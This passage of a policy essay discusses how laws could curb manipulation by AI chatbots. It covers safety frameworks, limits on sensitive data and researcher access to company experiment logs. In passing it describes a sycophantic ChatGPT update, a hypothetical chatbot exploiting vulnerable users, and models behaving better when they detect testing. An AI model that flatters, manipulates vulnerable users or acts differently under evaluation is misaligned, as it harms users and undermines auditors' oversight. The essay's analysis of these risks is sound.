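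In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks that its main safety framework tracks, and said it would handle the problem through other policies, such as its rules for users. But it has signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires signatories to assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. Meta declined to sign the code.

A chatbot that exploits 2% of its users would probably fall below thresholds for severe, large-scale harm. A test with 1,000 participants would include about 20 such people, and researchers usually exclude anyone in a crisis. Large human trials are also too slow and expensive to repeat for every update, and the update that made ChatGPT sycophantic might have looked too minor to need one. It is much cheaper to ask a model the same question with and without signs that the user is vulnerable. But testers have to guess which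 signs matter, and a model may behave better when it detects that it is being tested.

### Limits on sensitive data

Laws can also restrict the information that lets a system single people out. The DSA already bans platforms from targeting ads with profiles based on data about health, religion or political opinions. Advertisers may not lose much persuasive power, since personal data has added little in most political experiments. But after the EU adopted strict rules for political ads, which took full effect in October 2025, Meta and Google stopped selling such ads there altogether, and small parties lost a cheap way to reach voters.

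These limits also don't cover some vulnerabilities. The EU's highest court ruled in 2022 that data count as sensitive if they indirectly reveal a sensitive trait, but the legal list of such traits doesn't include loneliness or debt.

A total ban on inferring which users are vulnerable would backfire. A chatbot can't refer a suicidal user to a crisis line unless it detects that she is suicidal, and a company that keeps no record of who is vulnerable can't check whether those users fare worse than others. A better rule would let companies use such inferences to help people and to audit their own products, but forbid using them to choose ads, offers or the timing of messages.

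### Opening the experiment logs

Companies already hold much of the evidence that outsiders lack. A log of experiments would list each test a company ran, the versions it compared, the score it used to choose between them and the results for different groups of users. OpenAI's log for April 2025 would have shown outsiders why the company launched the sycophantic version of ChatGPT. Logs could also help outsiders check whether a company keeps ads separate from its chatbot's answers, as OpenAI promises to do.

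The DSA gives approved researchers a right to request data from very large platforms to study the risks those platforms create. Detailed rules that took effect in October 2025 include A/B test results as an example of such data. Platforms don't always cooperate. The Commission's first fine under the DSA, €120 million against X in December 2025, was partly for obstructing researchers' access to data.

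Companies object that logs contain trade secrets and private information. Regulators could largely address this by letting researchers analyse the data on secure computers without taking copies. A more serious problem is that companies may stop measuring harm if outsiders can read the results, especially after Project Mercury ended up in court filings. The law would therefore have to require some measurements as well as access to them. For example, it could require every large test to include a short survey on sleep, loneliness and regretted purchases.

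An auditor could miss harm to a few people even with a complete log, if the log contained only averages. If a chatbot manipulated 2% of its users, its average approval could rise so little that an auditor would probably overlook the change. Auditors would need separate results for people likely to be vulnerable, or permission to analyse individual records. In a service with a billion users, a group of one in 10,000 would still contain 100,000 people, which is more than enough for a separate comparison.
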